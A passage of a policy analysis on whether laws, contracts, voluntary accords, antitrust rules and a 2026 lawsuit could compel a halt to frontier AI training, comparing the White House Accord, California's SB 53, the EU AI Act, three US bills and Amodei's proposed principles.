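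A contract could establish all of this without a new law, but it would be hardest to enforce when a halt mattered most, because a laboratory that could lose years of work by stopping might withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. A legal power isn't sufficient either if the supervisor is reluctant to use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

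### Penalties: from a voluntary accord to a power to block training

Governments have adopted or considered few rules that could stop a training run, and no rule that clearly could is in force.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
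| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, within the EU | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | Yes in the July version, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Yes, as each release needs approval | Its approval rule covers only release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Yes, by limiting the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal in an essay | Yes | Yes |

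#### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure any problems get fixed.

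PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the Accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor might discover that a company had broken a promise to halt, but the Accord doesn't require companies to make one.

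#### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow the framework they publish and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation but can't use the law to order a halt.

Under California's SB 53, a company writes the framework that it then has to follow, so it has a reason to promise little. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the law, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it might be able to break one without violating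 the framework that California enforces.

There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because a company that could be fined for missing ambitious goals would probably stop publishing them. But people who read the scaling policy as a legal commitment would be mistaken.

SB 53 may also cover fewer models than its drafters expected. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most 2026 Claude models fall below that threshold, according to Kaplan's figures.

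#### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, a far larger penalty than California's.

The Commission can restrict a model's availability on the market, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web's October report on the EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, some lawyers argue that the law therefore doesn't cover incidents like the summer's hacks, which happened during tests. On that reading, a developer could keep training a dangerous model and using it internally, as long as it did not offer the model in Europe.

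#### The bills before Congress

Three American bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). A regulator who must wait until a catastrophe is imminent may act too late to prevent it.

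Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #167*, the White House did something similar without a statute in May, when it vetoed Anthropic's plan to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz doubted that this was legal. A licensing law would give the government clearer authority and companies clearer rules, though requiring a licence for release wouldn't restrict a model's use inside the company.

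The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, could make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. It could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

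The commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the act became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later, which would be June 2028 if Congress passed it today. The swarm of agents that Amodei feared in September could arrive well before then. The emergency power is therefore the part most likely to matter in time, and officials would have to use it before they had the evaluators to advise them on when to do so. The bill has one Republican supporter. Neither it nor the separate Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence outright, is law.

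#### Amodei's outline

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. These companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, not just before a release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no figures for these thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

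Under the remaining principle, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Training could continue during the wait, with people and older models doing the research. If a developer finished a much stronger model every 60 days, a 90-day wait would keep the models it used for research one or two generations behind the newest.

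The law would need to define "much more capable". Otherwise, a company could split a large advance into several small ones and never have to wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter but applies to any model that advances the frontier.

The outline is more demanding than a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability merely because they complied with it. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that compulsory reports and tests would constrain companies much, since a company determined to game them probably could.

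### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Without a law, developers would have to agree on limits among themselves, and Alaga and Schuett warned in 2023 that competition law might forbid this. A competition lawyer could see a shared limit on perplexity as an agreement among rivals not to improve their products. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as writing in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

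Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), American engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because cheap work could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected their argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Informal government approval does not give companies immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Developers that agreed on a pause at a meeting held under the White House Accord could face the same problem.

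EU law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That case differs from an AI halt because the carmakers held back a technology that would have protected people, not one that might endanger them. EU law allows exceptions for agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but an AI developer would have to show that its agreement qualified.

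No court has ruled on a pause in AI development, so the antitrust risk may be smaller than lawyers fear. Courts treat genuine safety standards more leniently than limits on output, and an agreement to use the same tests would be much easier to defend than a cap on capability. Companies can lobby together for a law, or ask the US Department of Justice whether it would challenge a particular plan, though its answer would not stop a customer or competitor from suing. The safest solution is a statute that sets the limit itself or exempts a specific kind of agreement.

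### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

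If the suit succeeded, it could stop training without new legislation, which none of the measures already in force can clearly do. It would also bind five developers at once, so none of them could object that the other four were continuing. It would not affect developers elsewhere.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case. California's unfair competition law lets judges order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must show that the practice has cost them money or property. A nonprofit can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it spent staff time responding to the practice. The judge would then have to decide whether building a product can be unfair because it might cause a catastrophe, and define "most advanced" precisely enough for engineers to obey. A court might well prefer to leave those decisions to Congress.

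It is fair to use executives' warnings as evidence, since investors and governments have relied on them too, but doing so could make companies more guarded about what they fear. Developers already have a reason not to admit that a model has reached a threshold, and a successful suit would give them another.

### Whether such rules protect incumbents

Some opponents suspect that leading companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that only companies with many lawyers could comply with Amodei's rules, so the incumbents would write them and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, also reports Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it.

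The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up like Argil would presumably be far below those levels.

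That answers the complaint for most start-ups, but not for a company trying to become a frontier developer. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take up 4% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the largest laboratories can most easily absorb such fixed costs.

The charge of protecting incumbents is much stronger against expensive audits than against a halt at a fixed level of capability. If developers had to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, where lower is better, a leader at 0.72 would soon reach the limit, while a rival at 0.80 could keep improving until it had almost caught up. The leader would keep its customers and chips but lose much of its technical advantage.

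Exempting small developers is also risky. As training methods improve, companies with little revenue will be able to build systems that only the largest could build before, and a halt that exempted them would not prevent the danger. Anthropic proposes to review its thresholds at least once a year for this reason. If the law eventually had to cover small developers, shared supervisors and rules proportionate to capability would reduce their costs, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest. They also insist that supervised laboratories must not write the rules, which is difficult to arrange while so many of the detailed proposals come from Anthropic and OpenAI.
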